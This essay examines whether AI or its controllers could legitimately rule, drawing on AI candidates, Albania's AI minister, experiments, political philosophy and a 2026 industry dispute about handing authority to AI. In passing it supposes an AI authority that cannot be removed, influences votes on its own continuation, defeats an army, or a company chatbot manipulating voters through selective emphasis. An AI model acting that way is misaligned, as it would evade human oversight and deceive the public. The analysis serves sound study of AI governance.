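In a few elections, candidates have built their whole campaigns around AI, winning between 0.3% and about 9% of the vote. People have been more favorable to AI in laboratory experiments. Most participants in one chose an algorithm over a human to divide their earnings, and most in another voted for a sharing rule that an AI had designed. In Albania, the prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister without asking voters first.

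### AI candidates

In each election the legal candidate was a human who promised to give an AI some part in the job. Victor Miller went furthest. He ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and said he would let a chatbot called VIC make the mayor's decisions. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, reports that 327 of about 11,500 voters chose him. A year earlier the lawyer Andrew Gray had stood for the British Parliament, promising to use Polis, a program that maps where people agree and disagree, to find out what constituents wanted. He got 99 votes out of 36,000. (Kayser-Bril calls this a general election, but it was a by-election.)

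| Election | What the AI would do | Who would hold the office | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Tokyo, 2018 | Work out policy from the city's data | Michihito Matsuda | About 4,000 (9%) |
| Danish general election, 2022 | Write the Synthetic Party's programme | The party's human candidates | None, as it never reached the ballot |
| By-election in northern England, 2023 | Find out what constituents want | Andrew Gray | 99 (0.3%) |
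| Mayor of Cheyenne, 2024 | Make the mayor's decisions | Victor Miller | 327 (2.8%) |
| Brighton Pavilion, British general election, 2024 | Talk to residents and collect their policy ideas, as "AI Steve" | Steve Endacott | 179 (0.3%) |

An artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party with a chatbot, Leader Lars, as its figurehead. The chatbot drew on the writings of Danish fringe parties, and the resulting programme included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average wage. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to stand and collected only a handful. Kayser-Bril describes a similar Russian attempt to put Alisa, a virtual assistant from the technology company Yandex, on the presidential ballot in 2018. Nothing indicates that the organizer tried to register Alisa as a candidate.

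These results are a weak test of whether people would let an AI govern, because voters who would tell a poll they accept an AI in office may still prefer another candidate. Suppose 30% of Cheyenne's voters would be happy with an AI mayor, but nine in ten of those like one of the ordinary candidates better. The AI candidate would then get 3% of the vote, which is about what Miller got.

Little-known independents tend to lose with or without a chatbot. To find out what the AI contributed, we would need to know how Miller or Endacott would have done with the same campaign and no AI. They quite possibly would have done worse, because the AI brought them international press coverage that few such candidates get.

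The 9% in Tama isn't strong evidence of enthusiasm either. The sitting mayor won easily, and only three people ran, so anyone who wanted to vote against him had two choices. Some of Matsuda's voters may have wanted an AI to run the city, and others may simply have wanted somebody new.

A vote for one of these men was also much safer than a vote for an AI ruler. Miller could have ignored VIC at any time, the city council would still have had its own powers, and Cheyenne would have elected another mayor four years later. Even a landslide would mostly have shown that people trusted a human to follow an AI's advice within the usual limits. The campaign did show that OpenAI, whose model VIC used, might also have had power over the mayor's office, because it took action against the chatbot for breaking the company's ban on political campaigning.

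### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot for Albanian public services. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a place in his new cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Rama put it in charge of overseeing all public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". He planned to transfer procurement decisions to Diella gradually, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

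Rama kept the legal power. A decree that month made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, as Kayser-Bril notes, and two weeks after the announcement Diella was "not really part of the government". Albania therefore had rule by a controller, which the government presented as rule by AI in one field.

Opposition leader Sali Berisha asked, "Who will control Diella?" He called the appointment unconstitutional and said his party would take it to the Constitutional Court, according to Channels TV. On 18 September, Rama gave the avatar the floor in parliament, where it said, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function" (DW). It also argued that the constitution does not mention flesh or blood, according to *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025). Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended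 the debate after 25 minutes.

Asking people to judge Diella by its function appeals to output legitimacy. It doesn't answer Berisha's question, because one man could still change how the system chooses road builders, even if it has chosen good ones for years. But the uproar is poor evidence of what people think about AI, because the same lawmakers disputed the result of the election that returned Rama to office and would probably have objected to most of his ministers.

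Ordinary Albanians did not vote on whether to have a digital minister. Rama began talking about appointing one in the summer of 2025, after his Socialists had won that year's election, so their victory can't count as approval of the idea. The protests in parliament and the lawsuits don't measure public opinion either.

One of those lawsuits concerns Diella's avatar rather than its powers. The actor Anila Bisha says the government used her face and voice for the avatar without her permission. She is suing the Council of Ministers, among others, at the Administrative Court in Tirana, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government denies misusing her likeness.

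A criminal investigation bears more directly on who controls the system. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and money. The suspect tenders didn't include Diella's development, and the investigation was ongoing in August 2026.

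Even so, the case lends weight to an objection Kayser-Bril raised a year earlier. Someone who wants to favour a bidder normally has to collude with officials, who might talk. If outsiders can't inspect the system, that person could instead alter the code or the training data without leaving a trace. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, which would help a great deal if the auditors were independent of both AKSHI and the prime minister. However, the government hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

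By late 2026 Rama was describing a smaller role for AI. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that every decision affecting the public needs a human institution behind it and a named person who can answer for it (Zëri's *Rama* (2026) has the speech in Albanian). In November he presented a new procurement model in which humans would still make the decisions. Work on its electronic system was only about to begin, according to Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government publication. Diella was doing roughly what it did before it became a minister. Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* reports that it guides people through 19 services on the government's website.

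On paper, this brings the plan closer to the advisory role that people tend to prefer for AI, but there may be other reasons for the change. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is aligning its procurement law with the EU's. The AI that might have replaced human decision-makers also doesn't exist yet, which makes it easy to promise that humans will decide.

Diella's new role may not be so small. Rama said Diella would supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. An official who signs after these steps could have little left to decide, like the German planners who could reject an AI's proposed wind-turbine sites but not add their own.

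Rama also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, to handle procurement processes. He hopes that once the two avatars have mastered the work, people will believe that winners win fairly and losers deserve to lose, and he says losing bidders will be able to check the process page by page (Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*). If they can, their reactions will test acceptance better than anything so far, because they have money at stake and a reason to complain. It will be harder to show that Diella reduced corruption, because by Rama's own figures the share of procurement procedures without open competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year, before the new system existed.

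### Choosing an algorithm to divide the money

Unlike the elections and Diella, the online experiment in *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) gave people a direct choice between a human and a machine. More than 200 people in Britain and Germany earned money by doing tasks. They could choose whether another person or an algorithm would then redistribute the earnings within each pair of participants, and more than 60% chose the algorithm.

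With 200 people, the margin of error on 60% is about 7 points, so most people like the participants would probably prefer the algorithm too. Fear of a biased human didn't explain the preference, although Chugunova and Luhan had expected the algorithm to appeal because it couldn't favour one group over another.

Afterwards, participants rated the decisions made by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mostly on their own earnings and their ideas of fairness. If a division followed a recognizable principle, such as equal shares or letting people keep what they had earned, they tolerated it even when they wouldn't have chosen it themselves. They reacted very badly to divisions that followed no principle.

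People can choose an algorithm and then like its decisions less than a human's. Perhaps participants held the machine to a higher standard than a person because they expected it to be perfectly fair. The polls cover only the choice, so they don't show whether people would like the decisions that followed.

The alternative to the algorithm was also unattractive. Participants couldn't divide the money themselves, and the human was a stranger whom nobody had elected or could question. When the Collective Intelligence Project let people choose to make their community's decisions themselves, most did. If each pair could have bargained over the money or elected someone to divide it, far fewer participants might well have chosen the algorithm.

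### A sharing rule designed to win votes

In the second experiment, participants voted on a rule rather than a leader. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published it in 2022 as *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster and colleagues). Four players received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined each player's share.

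Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 8, while the other three have 4 each and put in everything. The fund of 20 coins grows to 32. Three rules that humans might propose divide it like this:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Shares in proportion to coins put in | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 6.7 | 8.4 |

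To design a rival rule, Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and voted, then trained neural networks to imitate them. An AI tested rules on these simulated players and adjusted the rules to win as many votes as possible. The resulting rule resembled the last one in the table, but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under another, and voted on which to use for a further game. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three human rules. It also beat human referees who had practised dividing the fund.

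This is an impressive way to design rules, but it shows little about whether people accept an AI's authority, because the players were judging what the rule did for them. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known which ones were human.

A rule that wins votes can also leave the minority worse off. In the example, the last rule leaves the richer player with 8.7 coins (2 kept and 6.7 returned), fewer than the 10 they started with. The other three more than double their money and can outvote the richer player every time. Koster and colleagues raise this danger and say they aren't arguing for government by AI.

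### Are people more willing in practice than in polls?

People have been much less willing to choose an AI in elections than polls suggest, and somewhat more willing in the laboratory. Between a quarter and a half of people usually tell pollsters they would hand some government work to an AI. No AI candidate in the table got a tenth of the vote, while more than 60% of laboratory participants picked the algorithm to divide their earnings. Much of this gap is probably because voters could choose established politicians instead, while the participants' only alternative was a stranger.

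The laboratory figures are more favourable, but it would be a mistake to apply them to government. Participants played for small sums. In the investment game, they could learn what a rule did by playing ten rounds under it, which nobody can do with a criminal code or a pension system that takes forty years to pay out. Researchers outside the game also guaranteed that the vote would count, whereas an AI that ran a country, or the people who controlled it, might be able to influence the vote on whether its rule should continue.

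Leaving was easy, too. A participant who regretted choosing the algorithm lost a little money and never had to deal with it again, whereas citizens could be stuck with it for years. The ratings in the first experiment suggest that some citizens would regret the choice.

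## Can public support make centralized rule legitimate?

Suppose opinion changed and most people in a country wanted an AI, or the people who control one, to rule them. Their support would amount to descriptive legitimacy. The argument that it would also give the ruler a right to rule runs like this:

1. A central authority over AI, or an AI itself, would prevent disasters or make better decisions than anyone else.
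2. Most people accept its authority.
3. An authority that does better than the alternatives, and that most people accept, has the right to rule.
4. Therefore it may rule.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the claim about disasters is less certain than it looks, the public mostly hasn't accepted such an authority, and there are strong objections to the idea that being both competent and popular gives anyone a right to rule.

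### Would a single controller prevent disasters?

The case for concentrating control is partly arithmetic. Imagine an AI that could help its owner build a weapon capable of killing millions, and suppose each owner has a 1% chance of using it that way. With one owner, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. With 100 independent owners, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single controller can also take its time. Competing companies have a reason to cut their safety tests short, because a rival may release first, but a controller without rivals can test for another year. (This works only if there is one controller in the world. An American project that took over every American laboratory would still be racing China.)

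Opponents reply that 100 owners can also protect one another. For example, one owner's AI can design a vaccine against a virus designed by another's. If the other owners stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the risk would fall back to about 1%. The disagreement is largely about whether defences can work that well against weapons nobody has invented yet. Catching attackers in advance would require someone to watch what everyone does with their AI, which would itself be a form of centralized rule.

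The arithmetic also assumes that a person with sole control is no more dangerous than any one of the hundred. The historical record isn't encouraging. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, which had a parliament. The Congo, which he owned personally, had none, and his agents there killed and maimed people to get rubber. Some advocates of concentration think a person with sole control would be less dangerous, because rulers have done much of their worst out of fear, greed or ignorance, and someone with a loyal superintelligent AI would be safe, rich and well advised. Such a ruler wouldn't need forced labour, but also wouldn't need anybody's cooperation.

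Some people expect superintelligent AI to end democracy whoever controls it, because the controller would no longer need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to obey a president. Suppose a government research agency builds the first superintelligence and its director decides to keep it. Congress can order the director to hand it over and the president can send troops, but neither will achieve much if the AI can defeat the army. A president who controlled the AI could likewise stay in office after losing an election, so elections would continue only as long as the controller allowed them.

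This isn't inevitable. If AI improves slowly and many organizations have systems of similar strength, perhaps no controller will ever be able to defeat the others. A legislature could also require developers to train AI to refuse orders to overthrow the constitution, and send inspectors to check the training while it can still enforce this. Nobody knows whether either would work. Anyone who defends central control as a way to prevent disasters therefore has to count a controller nobody can remove among the possible disasters.

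### Do people accept it?

Even polls with favourable wording mostly find less than majority support for an AI lawmaker, and a recent poll found more direct opposition. Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies would regard as a success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The other 41% probably included some who were unsure.

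Teslo reads the results as a rejection of AI that has gone right. That may be too strong, because respondents who reject a world run by AI may doubt a pollster's assurance that all will be well and imagine a world where it has gone wrong.

A majority would still leave a minority who said no. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to increase it. They recruited 181 people through Prolific and asked them about workplace policies, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The experiment varied two things at random:

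- whether participants took part in an interview, in which an AI asked them aloud about their lives and opinions for 45 minutes
- whether they explored a chart that placed interviewees by their predicted support for the policy and let participants hear them describe their experiences

At the end, participants read what the majority had decided and why. All of them read decisions that contradicted their stated views. Those who had explored the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood other people better. But they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people they disagreed with.

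The AI in this experiment interviewed people, predicted their views and helped to display them, but it had no authority. The decision was presented as a majority vote, and it didn't change anyone's wages. The result suggests that people mind losing less when they have heard from the winners. That seems a good reason to accept a decision, but it could also make people more willing to accept a bad one. The software chose three people for each participant to hear, aiming to cover different positions. A controller who wanted to prevent opposition could instead choose the three people most likely to reassure that participant.

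### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones they are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation you need, but the right to perform it comes mainly from your consent.

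Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. These include many mistaken views, but not crazy or vicious ones. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably object to laws that rest on Catholic doctrine. Similarly, suppose an AI designs better tax laws than any parliament. People who doubt this are wrong but not crazy, so on Estlund's view the AI's superiority can't justify forcing its laws on them.

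Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (epistocracy is rule by those who know), explains why such doubts can be reasonable. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps people govern well, but argues that the educated may also share biases that outweigh the benefit. The economist Bryan Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research on what educated voters believe. Estlund replied, in an exchange on Cato Unbound (2006), that we now know to check for those biases, but there could be others that nobody has thought of. People who test AI systems have the same problem, because they can test only for the flaws they think to look for.

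Estlund still cares about results, because if fairness were all that mattered, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the truth and reasonable people can recognize that they do. In his view, democracy has to make better decisions than a coin toss would, but it doesn't have to outperform every expert.

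According to the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy, or rule by the well-informed, is at least less unjust than universal suffrage. He claims that incompetent people have no right to rule others, just as a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence. This argument doesn't require him to claim that experts have a right to rule.

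This is a fair point about voters, but disqualifying them wouldn't give an AI the right to rule. The AI and its controllers would also have to pass the test of competence, and somebody would have to set and mark it. If the controllers did that themselves, they would be judging their own right to rule.

Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy, since there are reasonable objections to every form of government. Caplan similarly argued that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate and that his question about what makes you boss sometimes has good answers. One advantage of equal votes is that they don't require anyone to accept that someone else is wiser. However, Estlund largely leaves open which objections count as qualified, and until someone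 settles that, Mulligan's objection has some force.

Two other works weaken the case for expert rule while relying less heavily on reasonable disagreement. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's argument doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy, but offers a modest argument for why more expertise doesn't always justify more authority. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is useful to people only if following the expert is easier than working out for themselves what to do, but that citizens who disagree about politics also disagree about who the experts are.

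People could check an AI's inflation forecasts against what happened, which they can't do with most politicians' promises. But they couldn't use the same kind of check to settle how much unemployment a country should tolerate to bring prices down. An AI with an excellent forecasting record might deserve trust about a policy's effects and still have no special claim to decide whether those effects are worth it.

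### When nobody can follow the reasoning

*The Threat of Algocracy* bases an objection to rule by algorithm on Estlund's work. Its author, Danaher, uses "algocracy" to describe situations where computer systems limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. He worries more about opaque systems than hidden ones. If a company hides how its software ranks welfare claims, a court can order it to open the files, but that doesn't help if the reasoning is too complex for any human to follow.

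Danaher considers whether people could resist algorithms by keeping them out of some public decisions, or accommodate them by finding ways to keep up with what they do. He thinks neither approach is likely to succeed without risking other things we value. Resistance gives up the benefits of a system that may be better, and accommodation works only if people's understanding improves as fast as the systems do.

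Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to a violation of the public's rights or of duties that rulers owe the public. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties, so Volkov doubts that standards designed for human rulers apply to it. This is a serious problem for anyone who imagines an AI ruling entirely alone. In nearer-term cases, though, human officials choose the system, pay for it and enforce its decisions. They still owe people an explanation, even if nobody understands the software.

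The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply the question to global governance in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They distinguish governance by AI from governance of AI, which is close to the distinction between rule by AI and rule by a controller. They argue that both need at least a minimum of democracy to be politically legitimate, even if they produce good outcomes. They find that much of existing global AI governance falls short of this standard, and they think that handing certain kinds of decision to AI would make it less legitimate. By the same standard, an international laboratory that kept everyone safe would not be legitimate if the people it affected had no say in running it.

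### What would count as consent?

If expertise doesn't confer authority, perhaps the public's agreement does. A patient's agreement to an operation counts because the surgeon has explained the risks, hasn't lied to get it, and can't go ahead if the patient changes their mind beforehand. Public agreement to centralized rule would have to meet the same three conditions.

Public support could make centralized rule legitimate only if people knew what they were agreeing to. The British experiment on public offices suggests that many would trust an AI-run service much less if they knew about the loss of control. People who approve only because they haven't been told about that loss have not agreed to it.

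Voters would also have to decide without being manipulated by those who stand to gain. Suppose a company offers to run a country's government with its AI, and half the voters ask that company's chatbot what to think of the offer. The chatbot could manipulate them without lying, by describing the benefits at length and mentioning the risks briefly at the end. Voters would need sources of advice that the company didn't control, and enough time to use them.

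Finally, people would need to be able to withdraw their agreement. That requires a legal right to end the arrangement, soldiers who will enforce that right, and officials who can still do the work of governing.

A critic could say that no government passes this test, since hardly anyone has been asked to consent to the state they were born in. Estlund agrees, and proposes basing authority on "normative consent" instead of actual consent. On his view, an authority can bind people who never agreed to it if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. His example is a society without criminal courts, where it would be wrong to reject a decent jury system.

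The best argument for centralized rule may be that only a central authority could stop a disaster such as an engineered plague. If that were true, refusing the authority might well be wrong. But its right to rule would come from the danger, not its popularity, so a poll with 60% in favour would add little. Estlund also requires that the authority's value be recognizable from every qualified point of view, but many sensible people doubt that AI will cause such a disaster, and others think central control would cause a worse one.

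### Sixty per cent, forever

In a hypothetical referendum, 60% of voters approve an AI authority with command of the police and the army. The law contains no way to abolish the authority, and within a year no other body in the country will be strong enough to try.

If a third of the 60% who voted yes assumed that parliament could end the arrangement later, only 40% of voters approved the one they got. Even if everyone understood it perfectly, support would fall to 48% if one in five yes-voters came to regret their vote, unless some opponents had changed their minds. A democracy could repeal an ordinary law at that point, but parliament could not end this arrangement.

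The electorate also changes. If people vote from 18 to 78 and there are equal numbers of every age, one sixtieth of the electorate is replaced each year. If 60% voted yes, spread evenly across ages, those voters make up half of the electorate after ten years (60% × 5/6) and 30% after thirty. By then, most people living under the authority will have voted against it or never voted on it. This also happens with old constitutions, but newcomers can amend those.

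A later poll couldn't make the authority's rule legitimate. Suppose that after twenty years 90% of people say they are happy with it. By then the authority has run the schools, or at least the systems that filter the news, for as long as many respondents can remember, and a person who wants to abolish it might hesitate to tell a pollster.

Mill thought people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. The 60% who support centralized rule go further, because they would also give up the freedom of the other 40%.

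One good reply is that democracies often make irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir, though the voters who do so can still vote on everything else afterwards. A stronger reply is that refusing may also be irreversible. If there is a real chance that millions will die without the authority, the 40% who refuse are asking everyone to accept that risk.

Often an expiry date would meet both worries. The voters could have the same protection for five years and then decide again, provided that somebody other than the authority could enforce their decision. The choice is harder if an authority that people could switch off would be useless, perhaps because a terrorist could switch it off too. Somebody would then have to judge whether the disaster or permanent rule is worse, and the referendum wouldn't settle that.

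### Courts and central banks

Democracies already give binding power to officials whom voters can't dismiss. Judges strike down popular laws, and central bankers raise the cost of millions of mortgages. If their power is legitimate, an AI authority's power might be too.

Such power is usually acceptable because it is limited and can be taken back, as the Bank of England's can. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank chooses the interest rate to meet it. Its governor serves a single eight-year term. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can temporarily take over decisions about interest rates, and Parliament can repeal the law that gave the Bank its independence. The Bank could not resist repeal, and plenty of economists outside it would know how to set interest rates.

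Other cases are less clear. American federal judges can serve for life, and removing one requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. But Congress can rewrite most of the laws they interpret, and courts rely on the government to enforce their rulings. The European Central Bank is harder to change, because revising its basic mandate requires a treaty ratified by every member state. A member state can still leave the European Union, though at great cost.

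These bodies all depend on others. A licensing authority for AI could easily do so too, with inspectors, a budget from parliament and no dangerous AI of its own. An authority that runs the world's most powerful AI might not depend on anyone. Even if its founding law copied every clause of the Bank of England's, it could still be impossible to remove, because the Bank is removable as much because it is weak as because the law says so.

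### The dispute of November 2026

Developers of the most powerful AI have begun to argue about the same questions in public. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that, according to Axios's sources, many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. People familiar with internal discussions said that some employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely, and in many cases think it should.

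They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control is irrational, or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars are safer than human drivers.

Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told *The New York Times* in February that society would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills also noted Amodei's remark that people will often want to keep control themselves, even if they decide less well than an AI would. The article included a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

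Executives at rival companies had been speaking against a handover without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Critics told Axios that giving up some decisions would put humanity on a slippery slope to losing its free will.

Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI, and that neither efficiency nor security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he also compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. Axios stood by its reporting.

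Amodei's main complaint was that the report had conflated handing governance to AI with letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He considers the first "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. His view of the second is mixed. He also said that AI may need limits when it helps to build the next AI.

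Anthropic's CEO accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he thinks they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. All of these companies, including Anthropic, stand to gain from appearing to be the responsible one, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading the week before.

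Altman's stated position is close to Amodei's. That month, Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea." If Amodei means what he wrote, he denies that better results give an AI the right to rule, even when safety is at stake.

Not everyone believes Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from his writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, disagrees, finding Axios's framing uncharitable and Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. But he also says that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for building superintelligent AI and staying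 in charge of it.

Someone can favor giving AI a life-critical task and still oppose government by AI, so Amodei's earlier remarks don't contradict his reply. But performing a task and governing can be hard to tell apart. An AI that matches donated kidneys to patients is completing a task but also deciding who lives. In a 2024 essay, Amodei mentioned a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to a standard derived from human values. Whether that counts as governing depends on who sets the standard and who can change it.

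Some people in the industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. He said in a lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by an AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists (*Handing over humanity*, 2026).

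People who put up with a ruler because they see no alternative haven't consented, so their tolerance would be an odd basis for legitimacy. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) objects more broadly that nobody voted to build machines that could replace people. Democratic control of a finished superintelligence would come late if the public had no say in whether companies should build it.

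### Three proposals

Most serious proposals for centralized control fall well short of rule by an AI. A single national project would bring a country's most advanced AI work under its government. A joint international laboratory would do the same for its member states. A licensing body would leave the work to companies but decide which of them may build or run the most powerful systems.

| | National project | International laboratory | Licensing body |
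|---|---|---|---|
| **Appeal** | National courts, unless secrecy keeps cases out | Mostly through member governments | National courts can review each licence |
| **Expiry** | The government must decide who keeps the AI | The members must divide or destroy the AI | Companies might carry on without limits |
| **Shared control** | Only if parliament, courts or opposition get a real role | Among governments, though not necessarily equally | Between the body and the companies |
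| **Reversal** | Hard once the army and ministries depend on it | Hard if the laboratory outgrows its members | Parliament can change or abolish it |

The surveys are most informative about appeals. In the British experiment, the lack of an effective appeal left trust lower than it was under human officials. The national project would be the most exposed to this problem, because governments could treat much of its work as a military secret. Citizens of a small member state would have trouble finding out where to complain about the international laboratory. A licensing body could provide appeals most easily, but it would have to hear from people harmed by a licensed system as well as from companies that want a licence.

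There is almost no evidence on whether an expiry date would make centralized rule more acceptable. The acceptance of emergency powers in the Asian surveys suggests that it might. Researchers could test this by telling half of a sample that the authority ends after five years unless voters renew it. A time limit would suit some of the three proposals better than others. When a licensing body expires, its restrictions on companies end too, so a regular vote on renewal seems safer than automatic closure.

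Public opinion on shared control leans against the national project. Americans who named a controller in the RAND survey tended to prefer partnerships, and few respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. Fortune also reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage the technology. Many people would therefore distrust a national project from the start, and its opponents would change with each new president.

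The international laboratory shares control among governments, but the American and Chinese publics, whose governments matter most here, don't prefer international rules to national ones. The experiments on world government suggest that a democratic element would help. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Ordinary people would have a more direct role than they do through their governments' delegates, though the assembly would still need those governments to carry out its decisions.

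A licensing body has the best support in polls. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. The survey was conducted in spring 2024, and an authority that monitors AI would not necessarily have the power to stop a company from building it. Still, an independent regulator is much closer to a licensing body than to a laboratory with a monopoly.

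Licensing would also be the easiest arrangement to reverse. In the British experiment, dependence on the AI damaged trust about as much as the lack of an appeal did. A national project would invite such dependence, since a government that owned the best AI would want to use it everywhere. Members of an international laboratory could stop funding it, but that would achieve little if it no longer needed their money. Parliament could quickly abolish a licensing body, but the danger would lie mostly in the companies, which few Americans trust to make decisions about AI and which would still own the most powerful systems.
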